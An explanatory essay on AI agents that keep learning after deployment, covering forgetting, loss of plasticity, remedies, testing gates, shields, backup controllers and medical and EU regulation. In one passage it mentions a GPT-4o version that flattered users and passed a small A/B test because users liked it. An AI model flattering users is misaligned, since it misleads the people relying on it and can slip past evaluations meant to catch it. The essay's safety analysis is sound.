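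A learning system can treat a missing reward as a bad one. If the user of a walking app leaves the phone at home, the step counter shows zero even if they went for a walk. Suppose an evening prompt works 80% of the time, but the phone misses 30% of the resulting walks. The app will estimate the prompt's success rate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% and favour an alternative that works 60% of the time and whose walks are always recorded. Meta's reward model had a cruder version of this problem. Its training data counted every message without a heart as a 0, although only about 0.1% of messages get one. The model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, which rarely get hearts, and the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

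*Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies agents whose actions determine whether they see a reward. Such an agent may have to take an action that brings no reward itself, such as pushing a button to turn on a monitor, before it can learn which other actions are good. An agent that considers only the rewards it has seen so far has little reason to push the button.

When rewards arrive late, designers may use a faster substitute. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) discusses push notifications whose real outcome arrives far too late to train the agent, so developers train it on a quick proxy instead. An agent that waits for the real outcomes may lose those that arrive after a cut-off, a problem that *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) addresses. This loss is particularly harmful when failures take longer to report than successes. Suppose 70 of 100 decisions succeed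 and all 70 successes are reported in time, but only 15 of the 30 failures are. The success rate then appears to be 70/85, or 82%, instead of 70%.

Rewards can also go to the wrong action. *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (2025) notes that an advertising platform may see only the overall click rate for a group of adverts, not which advert people clicked. Composer has a similar problem on long tasks, because one call to a tool that doesn't exist, among hundreds of valid calls, hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a training signal at the point of the mistake. The training program inserts a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities at that step without the hint.

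A basic learning rule will use whatever number it receives as the reward r, so designers have to decide in advance what happens when the signal fails. In the Oralytics trial, if recent data were missing or malformed, the agent stored the record but did not use it in an update. If the agent could not choose actions normally, the system sent prompts with a fixed probability of 50%. It also prepared a schedule for the full 70 days, so participants would still get some prompts if the connection failed.

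The fallbacks handled failures the software could detect. As more people joined, requests for data exceeded a limit and came back empty, so the agent could not work out one participant's current situation. An automatic email alerted the engineers, who changed how the system requested data.

Trella and colleagues report another fault, this one outside the agent. The program that passed on the agent's decisions did not wait long enough for them and sent blank schedules to some participants' phones. Clinical staff noticed that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled, and engineers fixed the fault the next business day. The team also recorded which participants and decisions the fault had affected. Without such a record, an update could attribute good or bad results to prompts that nobody had received.

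## What repeated updates do to a neural network

Even if every reward is correct and arrives on time, an agent can lose skills by continuing to learn. An agent with a look-up table changes only one entry per outcome, but a neural network keeps all its skills in the same weights, which leads to two failures. In **catastrophic forgetting**, training on new data destroys earlier skills. In **loss of plasticity**, the network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Behdin and colleagues reasonably attribute both failures to neural networks rather than to continual learning itself, but nearly all capable agents use neural networks.

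### How an icy winter can erase a dry-day skill

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut down a ramp. The ramp is 2 minutes faster than the long way round on dry days and 4 minutes slower on icy days. The robot estimates the ramp's value as w + d on dry days and w + i on icy days, so both estimates share the weight w. All three weights start at 0.

During a dry autumn, the estimate has to rise from 0 to 2. The usual update changes both active weights equally, so w and d each end at 1. When the ice comes, the estimate starts at w + i = 1 and has to fall to −4. The updates subtract 2.5 from each active weight, which leaves w at −1.5 and i at −2.5.

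The icy-day estimate is now correct, but the dry-day estimate has dropped from 2 to −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, even though the robot has not had a dry day since autumn and every reward was accurate. In spring the robot will avoid a ramp that would save it 2 minutes, and it will keep avoiding the ramp if it never explores.

The three weights could have supported both skills, since both estimates are correct when w = 1, d = 1 and i = −5. The winter updates did not reach these values because the winter data contained nothing about dry days.

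Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in simulated parking. Their agents practised four kinds of parking space one after another, for 500,000 steps each. An agent trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, quickly lost its ability to park in perpendicular spaces once it started practising on spaces at a 25-degree angle. When the researchers mixed all four kinds from the start, the agent learned each about as well as if it had practised that kind alone. The network evidently had the capacity for all four skills, and the order of the data caused the loss.

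### Why rare skills are most exposed

A robot that meets dry days every week can relearn the ramp quickly, as long as it sometimes tries it. An emergency manoeuvre needed only once in 10,000 decisions is much harder to retain. Between two emergencies, 9,999 updates adjust the shared weights to ordinary work, and none of them corrects the effect on the manoeuvre. The average reward may even rise during this period. The loss shows up in the agent's rewards only at the next emergency, when the manoeuvre fails.

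A fault detector shows how much a network can lose after only two further rounds of training. In *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026), a network learned to recognise faults in a boiler and then trained on two other parts of the system. Its score for boiler faults, which counts both missed faults and false alarms, fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.821. (This network classified sensor readings and did not choose actions, but its weights are open to the same kind of interference.)

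The usual measures of forgetting can miss such damage because they compare an agent's skill right after it learned a task with its skill at the end of training. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, show that an old skill can drop sharply when a new task begins and then recover partly or completely. A researcher who measures only at the end of each task may see a small loss or none. With an ungated agent, people would be relying on it during any such drop.

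*ContinualDrive* (2026) reports a different way to miss lost skills, in software that plans a car's path. After a series of updates, one type of planner scored 0.135 lower in simulated driving than the version originally deployed, yet the standard forgetting measure was −0.007, practically zero. Most of the damage happened during the updates that taught each new task, and the standard measure includes only losses after those updates. Tests for lost skills therefore need to compare a new version with the one people originally approved.

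### Networks that stop learning

Researchers had known about catastrophic forgetting for decades when Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) published *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, the landmark demonstration of the other failure, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. They paired up 1,000 classes of pictures from the ImageNet collection to make a long sequence of tasks, such as telling stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

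On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some step sizes they did worse. Dohare and colleagues saw this decline with many network designs and settings. Changing the step size affected when the decline began but did not prevent it.

They also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk forwards with PPO, and changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. The ant walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. A specially tuned optimizer helped, but the ant still declined after the first few changes.

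Another run is more worrying, because the floor stayed the same throughout. The ant improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. A reinforcement learner changes its own data whenever it changes its behaviour, so its network has to keep adjusting even in a stable world. A copy frozen at 3 million steps would presumably have kept walking. The advice that the best agents never stop learning therefore depends on a learning method that, unlike standard PPO in this run, can keep going.

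Some deployments are too short for the loss of plasticity to matter. Dohare and colleagues note that it may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. In a test on handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, although even the largest lost some.

### Dormant units and growing weights

One suspected cause is that parts of the network stop responding to input. Many networks consist of units that output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. Suppose a unit computes 2x − 1, where x is always between 0 and 1. If updates turn this into 2x − 3, the result is negative for every x, and the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to the 2 or the 3 no longer affect the output, so the gradient for both is zero and the learning rule doesn't change them. Researchers call such a unit **dormant** or dead. In the digits test, up to 25% of units were dead after 800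 tasks. With Adam, the default optimizer in deep reinforcement learning, the figure reached about 60%.

Growing weights are the other main suspected reason that networks stop learning. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that weights tend to grow during training and that gradients shrink in proportion, so weights ten times as large receive gradients a tenth of the size. The step size set by the developers stays the same, so the smaller gradients make the network learn more and more slowly until it stalls.

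It is still unclear how far these cause the loss of plasticity and how far they are symptoms of it. Dohare and colleagues tried Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training. The network had about as many dead units and about as much weight growth as under ordinary training but lost more plasticity, so something else must contribute. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) proposes a broader indicator, the share of inputs for which each unit is active. The distribution of these shares tracked plasticity across different methods and network designs, but this doesn't establish that it causes the loss.

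Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, trained networks without the usual gradients. They used neuroevolution, in which a program makes many slightly altered copies of a network, tests them all, and keeps or combines the best. Dormant units did not accumulate in these networks, and drifting weights did not reduce their ability to learn. This suggests that the symptoms come from gradient-based training and not from change in the environment. One form of neuroevolution had the best balance of learning and remembering in 8 of 18 settings, and no gradient-based method significantly beat it in any of them. But neuroevolution has to test whole populations of altered policies, which is fine in a simulator but hard to justify on a working robot.

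### What the remedies cost

In the ramp example, three remedies against forgetting would all have worked:

| | w | d | i | Dry-day estimate (correct: 2) | Icy-day estimate (correct: −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the dry autumn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After the winter, without protection | −1.5 | 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −4 |
| With replay of dry days | −0.67 | 2.67 | −3.33 | 2 | −4 |
| With a penalty on changes to w and d | 1 | 1 | −5 | 2 | −4 |
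| With w and d frozen | 1 | 1 | −5 | 2 | −4 |

**Replay** mixes stored records of old situations into the new training data. It has worked best of the three, but it protects a skill only while those records are kept. One of the parking agents used SAC, an off-policy method, and kept its last million steps in a buffer. It could still do perpendicular parking long after the PPO agent had lost the skill, but it began to forget at around step 1.25 million. By then, new records had replaced half of the perpendicular parking records in the buffer.

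A buffer of this kind is poorly suited to preserving rarely used skills. If an emergency occurs once in 10,000 steps, a million records contain about 100 emergencies, and after a long quiet period they contain none. Developers can reserve space for such cases if they know in advance which ones matter.

Replay also works poorly for policy-gradient agents, because their updates need data from the agent's current version. An agent like Composer does better to practise old tasks again in a simulator, which produces fresh data. The mixed parking sessions in effect did this, and PPO performed well in them. A company with a good simulator can run such practice every night, but a robot can't do it on its own.

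**Elastic weight consolidation** (EWC) stores no old situations. It adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss on the new task + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how important the weight was to that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ramp example, weight i had no effect on dry days, so its importance is zero and it can absorb the whole change. The original method stores θ* and F for every old task, which takes 8 MB per task for a network with a million four-byte weights. A later variant merges the penalties and needs only 8 MB in total.

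EWC reduced forgetting only slightly in two studies. When Nolle and colleagues added it to PPO, the average change in performance on earlier tasks improved from −0.904 to −0.764 with the best settings they tried. In the nuclear monitoring study, average forgetting was 0.135 with EWC and 0.139 without it. A real network probably has few weights that can change as freely as i. A stronger penalty can also prevent the agent from learning the new task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that accumulating protections without a rule for relaxing them does not secure lifelong learning.

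Dohare and colleagues introduced **continual backpropagation** to preserve a network's plasticity. The method scores each unit by a running average of its output multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. Periodically, it gives a unit with a very low score new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the reset does not disturb what the network currently computes. In one experiment, it reset one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates. With this method and a slight penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving throughout 50 million steps on the constant floor.

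McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, dispute that full resets are safe over longer periods. They ran a similar ant for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million, and compared several reset methods. Only their own method, which moves little-used units part of the way back towards random starting values, avoided a lasting collapse in all 15 runs. On a sequence of simple video games, the final score was 52 with partial resets, 6 with continual backpropagation and 2 with no resets. The researchers were testing their own method, and their ant ran in a different simulator with different rewards. Still, the results give reason to doubt that the problem is solved.

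Resets may also endanger rarely used skills. Dohare and colleagues' running average gives each new observation a weight of 1%, so activity from 1,000 updates ago has almost no influence. A unit that matters only in emergencies could therefore look useless and lose its weights. *PRIME* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods that judge units only by their activity, since these cannot distinguish an expendable unit from one that is still learning something. More generally, Nisioti and colleagues found that the gradient-based methods designed to restore plasticity did so but also increased forgetting.

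**Freezing the core** of the network and training only a small added part prevents any change to the core. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), a fault detector with a frozen core showed no forgetting on a standard set of product images. An operator can also remove the added part to restore the original system. For language models, the added part is usually a LoRA adapter, a set of thin trainable layers. According to Transformer, an adapter needs only about as much memory as a short phone video, but it cannot handle large changes of skill.

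An adapter added to a network can itself forget earlier tasks. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) trained one adapter on several tasks in a row. Without protection against forgetting, on one of two task sequences, the adapter ended up no better than a program that copied the answer from the most similar training example. Replay removed nearly all of the forgetting but required storing old examples.

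### Old data rebuilt from the weights

Many factories cannot use replay because they do not keep their old data. The volume of data, company rules or technical systems may prevent them from doing so. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) tested a way round this at the engineering company Bosch, with models that predict when machines need maintenance. They used data from a high-volume precision-machining process, also tried the method on streaming machine data, and report large performance gains.

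Their method recovers approximate training data from the network itself. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the steps. For certain kinds of network, theory predicts that the trained weights come close to a weighted sum of the gradients for individual training examples. The program starts with random examples and adjusts them until their gradients add up to the actual weights. It then mixes these reconstructed examples with the new data, as in ordinary replay.

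The study is good evidence that forgetting matters in ordinary industrial work and that developers can reduce it without an archive. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the Bosch models make predictions and do not learn by reinforcement. A policy-gradient agent would still face the problem of stale data. The reconstruction also poses a security risk, because anyone who obtains the weights can try to recover the training data in the same way.

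### What fits on a small device

A battery-powered device has little memory and energy to spare. Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel (2026), in *Hypnos*, cite replay buffers of 3 to 98 MB for one image-recognition task, which is ten to a hundred times what a typical microcontroller can hold on its chip. In their own system, the device runs a frozen network during the day and stores one average, or "prototype", per class of object. Each labelled image moves its class's prototype slightly, without gradients. At night, the charger retrains the upper part of the network, using 5.5 MB for replay.

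The device draws about 33 milliwatts, and the complete system reached 78.6% accuracy on a standard test, better than earlier systems of its kind. But it relies on the charger to consolidate what it has learned. Without a charger, a data centre or its old data, a device has fewer options. It can use EWC if it has room to store two extra copies of the trainable weights, but EWC gives only weak protection against forgetting. Continual backpropagation needs no old data and little extra memory, but it does not prevent forgetting, and the device has to compute gradients. Reconstruction saves storage but requires a long calculation that would strain a small processor.

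The most practical remaining choice is a frozen core with a small trainable part, perhaps with a few stored examples of each vital situation. An agent could use the frozen core to interpret sensor data and learn only a few action values from the core's output. This would limit it to distinctions the core already makes. If the core represents wet and icy ramps identically, the robot cannot learn to treat them differently, however many times it slips.

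## Testing and limiting a system that keeps changing

A frozen core limits what later learning can damage, but the trainable part on top can still change a robot's choices after any test. Anyone approving such a robot needs to know how far old test results still apply to the new version, and what will stop the robot if that version is worse.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a delivery robot completes 3,000 test runs without a collision. If its true collision rate per run were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, but they can't conclude that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, when no trial fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials.

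This result holds only for the version tested. If the developers update the robot every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, they produce 33.6 versions a week, and testing each one to the same standard takes about 100,000 trials.

| Failure rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Trials needed, all without failure | Trials per week with an update every five hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
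| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 3 million | 100 million |

A real robot can't run the 100,000 trials a week that a simulator may manage. The robot that practised with GPT-5.6 Terra as its judge made one attempt every 47 seconds. At that pace, 3,000 attempts would take 39 hours, and the developers would have produced seven more versions by then.

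The calculation also assumes independent trials. If the robot goes past the same 30 street corners 100 times each, and either always copes with a given corner or always fails there, the testers have run only 30 independent trials. They can then rule out only a failure rate above about 10% of corners. Rare situations may also never come up during testing. If an emergency occurs in one run in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 ordinary runs contain none. Testers can stage only the emergencies they have thought of.

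Frequent testing also gives bad versions many chances to pass. Suppose every new version has a collision rate of 0.1%, which the operator considers too high. Each has a 5% chance of completing the test without a collision, so the chance that at least one of 34 versions passes is about 83%. An operator who tests every five hours therefore needs a stricter test than one who tests once a year.

### Why a small update is not a small risk

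Keeping each update small doesn't remove the need for most of this testing, because small differences in behavior can add up over a run. Suppose that in any situation there is at most a 1% chance that the new version chooses differently from the tested one. Over 50 steps, the chance that the two always make the same choice is then at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. Up to about 39.5% of runs can diverge, and after that the robot may be in situations that the tested version never reached.

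| Chance of a different choice at each step | Runs that can diverge within 50 steps | Runs that can diverge within 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

These figures are upper bounds, and most divergences are harmless, such as passing a puddle on the left instead of the right. But knowing the size of the update guarantees only that the true figures are no higher. If the tested version collided in 0.1% of its 50-step runs, the new one could in principle collide in 39.6%. To guarantee an increase of no more than 0.1 percentage points, the developers would have to limit the difference to about 0.002% per step, which leaves little room for learning.

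A limit on the average difference between versions is even weaker. If one decision in 10,000 is an emergency, a new version can reverse every emergency response and still differ from the old one in only 0.01% of its choices.

Small updates also add up. After 34 updates of up to 1% each, the robot may choose differently from the tested version in up to 34% of cases. PPO, the policy-gradient method that the parking agents used, discourages large changes within a single update, but it does this to keep training stable. Anyone relying on an old test has to measure how much the robot's choices now differ in total from the tested version's. A limit on that difference still assumes that a small change in choices means a small change in results, but near a cliff one changed choice can send the robot over the edge.

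### Gates, rollback and staged release

A gate like Composer's depends on tests that resemble real use and on a sensible choice of what to measure and what to compare it with.

In *AEGIS* (2026), Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues describe such a gate, which they built for medical software. One of their examples is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The gate tests every retrained version on the same 4,067 patients, whose records it keeps out of training. It rejects a version that catches fewer than 65% of sepsis cases. It refers a version to clinicians if that share is below 66%, or more than 1.5 percentage points below the original version's 72.3%.

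One version caught 70.2%. That was above the minimum, but too far below the original, so the gate sent it for review. If a gate instead compared each version only with the one before it, 33 permitted losses of 1.5 points could add up to almost 50 points within a week of five-hourly updates. (The next version caught only 69.7% of cases and passed, which is hard to reconcile with the same rule.)

The choice of measure mattered even more. When the researchers added 25,000 corrupted records to the training data, the share of sepsis cases caught fell to 42.8%. But the AUC, a common measure of how well a program ranks sick patients above healthy ones, was 0.912, compared with 0.922 for the original program. A gate based only on the AUC would probably have released a program that missed more than half of all cases.

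The gate rejected this version, and a separate alarm went off because the version already in use was also failing on the new data. **Rollback**, a return to an earlier version, is no help in that situation. It helps only if the earlier version still works and restoring it can limit the harm already done.

Behdin and colleagues sensibly advise developers to keep fallback policies in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. But they want developers to treat saved parameters as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", which seems a mistake for any system that can hurt people. Without a label on each version, nobody can tell which tests a version passed or which one was running when something went wrong.

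Afdideh and colleagues engineered the failures in the sepsis example, so the example shows that the decision rules work as intended but not how often they would catch real faults. They also tested their drift detector on real patients from a second hospital. With batches of at least 500 patients, it detected the change every time and raised no false alarms on patients from the first hospital. It was less reliable with small batches. It also checks only the distribution of patients' measurements, so it would miss a change in what the same measurements mean for a patient's risk, such as one caused by a new treatment.

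In a **staged release**, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users and waits before extending it to the rest. This works well at the scale of Cursor's Tab, which handles 400 million requests a day. One percent of that traffic is about 170,000 requests an hour, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests would appear about 17 times in the first hour. Faults take longer to appear in a small fleet. If an operator with 100 delivery robots gave the new version to one robot that makes 50 deliveries a day, that robot would need 60 days to complete 3,000 deliveries.

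Staged release depends on faults appearing quickly and on somebody recognising them, and a trial can reveal a safety problem only if it measures safety. A version of GPT-4o that flattered users did well in OpenAI's small A/B test because users liked it. Behdin and colleagues present Lyft's switchback trials as a form of safety validation, but the published results mostly concern service and revenue.

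### Constraints, shields and backup controllers

The designers of an ungated agent can't rely on such tests, so they have to limit what it learns or what it can do.

In **constrained reinforcement learning**, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward, and it learns to maximize its return while keeping the expected cost below a limit. A common method subtracts the cost, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda), from the reward. The training program raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below.

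Suppose a robot can take a fast route, worth 10 points, on which it collides in 0.4% of runs, or a slow route, worth 8 points, on which it collides in 0.05%. Its average collision rate must not exceed 0.1%. The best policy is to take the fast route on one run in seven, since (0.4 + 6 × 0.05)/7 = 0.1. Because the limit applies only to the average, the robot takes as much risk as it allows. An operator who wants the robot never to take the fast route needs something other than a limit on the average.

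The method also relies on the agent's cost estimates, which come from experience. An agent can therefore exceed its limit early in training, as the one in the simulated navigation task did. A harm that is not included in the cost signal has no effect on λ.

A **shield** blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe two places to put one. A shield in front of the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield behind the agent checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

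One of their examples is a controller for a water tank. In a simplified version, the tank holds 100 litres, and the valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and stays open for at least three seconds once opened. A level of 95 litres is still safe, but if the agent opens the valve then, the level could reach 101 litres before the valve can close. The shield therefore has to stop the agent from opening the valve at any level above 94 litres.

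Designers calculate such limits by working backwards from the outcome they want to prevent. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) gives the formal condition that a state is safe only if the controller can stay within the safe states forever, whatever the environment does.

This calculation does not involve the agent's parameters, so the shield will still block the same actions even if the agent updates after every outcome. That makes shields attractive for ungated agents, and they also make exploration less dangerous. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that calculates a shield once, before training, for small grid worlds. In one of them, the agent has to cross a slippery floor next to lava. Since a slip is always possible, the tool calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever ending up in the lava, and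 designers set a threshold for the risk they accept. In another world, an opponent tries to catch the agent. The tool calculates the shield for the worst the opponent could do, so the agent can work on its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error.

The tool automatically generates its model of each grid world, and users don't need to inspect it. A real street is harder to model. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the designers already have a suitable simplified model of the environment, but getting one is probably the hardest part in practice.

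If a plumber fits a wider pipe that lets in 3 litres a second, the old shield still allows the agent to open the valve at 94 litres, and the tank can overflow. It can also overflow if the level sensor reads 5 litres too low. A shield that designers calculate once is a kind of fixed policy, so it can also go out of date.

A shield covers only what designers can specify and sensors can detect. "Keep the level below 100 litres" meets both conditions, as long as the sensor works. "Stay a metre away from people" is easy to specify, but it protects only the people the robot's cameras recognise. Some failures involve no forbidden action. Composer, for instance, asked too many clarifying questions, though each was acceptable on its own.

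A **backup controller** is a simple program that takes over when the learning agent gets too close to a limit. Engineers often call this arrangement a simplex architecture. They verify the backup and the switching rule, so the learning agent can be as complicated as they like.

Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres a second, switching to the backup takes 0.2 seconds, and the brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second. The robot covers 0.4 metres before the brakes act and 2 metres while braking, so the switch has to begin at least 2.4 metres from an obstacle. On ice the brakes might be half as effective. The robot would then need 4.4 metres, and if the switch still began at 2.4 metres, the robot would hit the obstacle at about 1.4 metres a second. The proof is valid only for the braking power the engineers assumed.

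The backup also needs a safe action it can take. A delivery robot can stop on the pavement, but an aircraft needs a backup that can fly and land it. Designers have to decide what the agent learns from a takeover. If the reward doesn't include a penalty for takeovers, the robot may learn to drive fast towards obstacles and leave the braking to the backup.

### Whether a fixed policy is safer

An operator can avoid much of this work by freezing the parameters. Behdin and colleagues write that engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively, list its failures and establish the limits of its performance before release. But they argue that freezing the policy is not safer, because the world keeps changing and a fixed policy either gets worse or needs human intervention, both of which carry risks.

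The case for fixed policies is overstated. Nobody can test a large neural network exhaustively, and even a good test result goes out of date when conditions change. For example, the US had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning by June 2026, and Afdideh and colleagues write that devices on the market are generally locked. Yet a locked device could gradually lose accuracy for years without appearing in the US database of adverse events, because such a loss is not a reportable event.

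But the reply is also too strong. It shows that somebody has to monitor a fixed policy and sometimes replace it. Retraining or gated updates can do that, so it is not a reason to prefer an agent that changes itself without a test. Behdin and colleagues do not compare the risks of human intervention with those of a bad update. They also cite the large literature on safe reinforcement learning, including the work of Alshiekh and colleagues, as a sign that adaptation is necessary for safety. But the shields in that work restrict a learning agent, so they are better evidence that learning itself needs safeguards.

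Behdin and colleagues also suggest that a continual learner could adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch. This is the least convincing part of their reply, because someone would still have to add a new speed limit to the reward, and the agent would then learn it mainly by breaking it and being penalized. If an engineer instead added the limit to a shield, the robot would obey it from its first run.

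A learning robot can have a lower average collision rate than a fixed one even if an occasional update goes badly wrong. Suppose a fixed robot has a collision rate of 0.1% at release, and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month as the city changes. A learning robot stays at 0.1%, except that one update in 1,000 goes wrong and raises the rate to 5% until the next update five hours later. The learning robot's average is about 0.105%, and the fixed robot's rate passes that within two days.

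On average, the learning robot is clearly safer here. But about every seven months, it has a five-hour period in which it collides in one run out of twenty. That may be tolerable for a slow machine that carries parcels, but if five such hours could kill many people, the average is the wrong measure. The example also favors the learning robot by assuming that the next update repairs the fault. A faulty version collects the data used to train its successor, and those data may be no better than the version that produced them.

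A fixed policy also makes accidents easier to investigate. Engineers can feed the recorded inputs into the same parameters and see what the agent would do. If its performance drops, they know that something outside the parameters has changed. With a learning agent, the cause could be a change in the world, the agent or both.

Behdin and colleagues write that the goal is to "make adaptation safer than stagnation". That seems achievable where changes are gradual, feedback is quick and accurate, and a single mistake does little harm, as with their rusting pendulum. Their practical advice is more cautious than their thesis. They recommend continuously monitoring safety limits and running stress tests before release, in which developers disturb the rewards or distort what the agent observes. For systems that can do serious harm, a gated agent that has passed such tests looks like a better choice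 than an ungated agent or one that nobody updates.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators usually approve a particular product, and a significant change may need a new approval. Repeated approval is impractical for software that changes every month, let alone every five hours. Regulators can instead approve a range of future changes together with the product. States face a similar choice when they review weapons that learn.

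#### Medical devices in the United States

In December 2022, Congress wrote **predetermined change control plans** into US law, which let a manufacturer get permission for certain later changes when it applies to sell a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A plan must describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

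In its December 2024 text, the FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test with criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the agency could then seize it.

The FDA text also covers automatic software updates, which it calls "continuous learning". The manufacturer should state how often updates will come, and whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. The FDA suggests guardrails that define the range of automatic updates. Learning in operation is therefore possible in principle, but it is hard to see how an ungated agent could meet the testing requirements, since it uses each change before anyone can check it against the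 criteria.

Manufacturers have used the plans cautiously. In November 2024, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. Only 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had even an ordinary plan, according to a study that Eglovitch (2026) describes in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, is one device with such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to it. The developers retrained the program, locked it, and tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original, and the developers compared its results for subgroups of patients with those of the previous version. Among the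 four arrangements, Fibresolve is a retrained system whose owner obtained permission in advance.

The FDA also has a rule that limits gradual drift. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to an older device. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new one with the version from before those changes. A changed version can become the standard for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. Like the fixed reference in the sepsis gate, this rule stops a series of small changes from moving the standard unnoticed.

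In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about how to handle medical devices built on generative AI. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a summary in the National Law Review (2026), lists possible continuous adjustment after deployment among the features that may create new risks. One proposal is a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors. The discussion paper has no legal force and does not change the rules on plans.

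#### The EU AI Act

The European Union has put a similar idea into binding law. Article 43(4) of its AI Act requires any high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" to have a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider defined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The feedback loop in predictive policing is an example.

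The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define future changes. A guaranteed score on a named test would be much more useful to an assessor than "the weights may change," which would cover any change and so give no information. Afdideh and colleagues note that no EU instrument yet has an equivalent of the FDA's plans.

These duties are also not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15 and the provider's duty to carry out the assessment. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according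 to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

Systems on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. The regulation's explanation of this rule mentions design but not learned parameters. A provider whose system keeps learning therefore can't be sure how long the exemption lasts, and so has a reason to freeze the system.

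#### Aviation in Europe

Aircraft remain largely outside these provisions. The European Union regulates them under separate aviation law, and the European Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes the detailed rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in operation. Developers can still use data from real flights to train a better model, but under this approach the aircraft keeps flying with the old one until the new one is approved.

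## What a weapon could learn in the field

Armed forces have a stronger reason than most civilian operators to want systems that adapt quickly, because an enemy is trying to make the current version fail. An airline can keep flying with last year's software while a regulator checks the new version, but an army at war loses people and equipment while it waits. However, armed forces also have much worse feedback to learn from.

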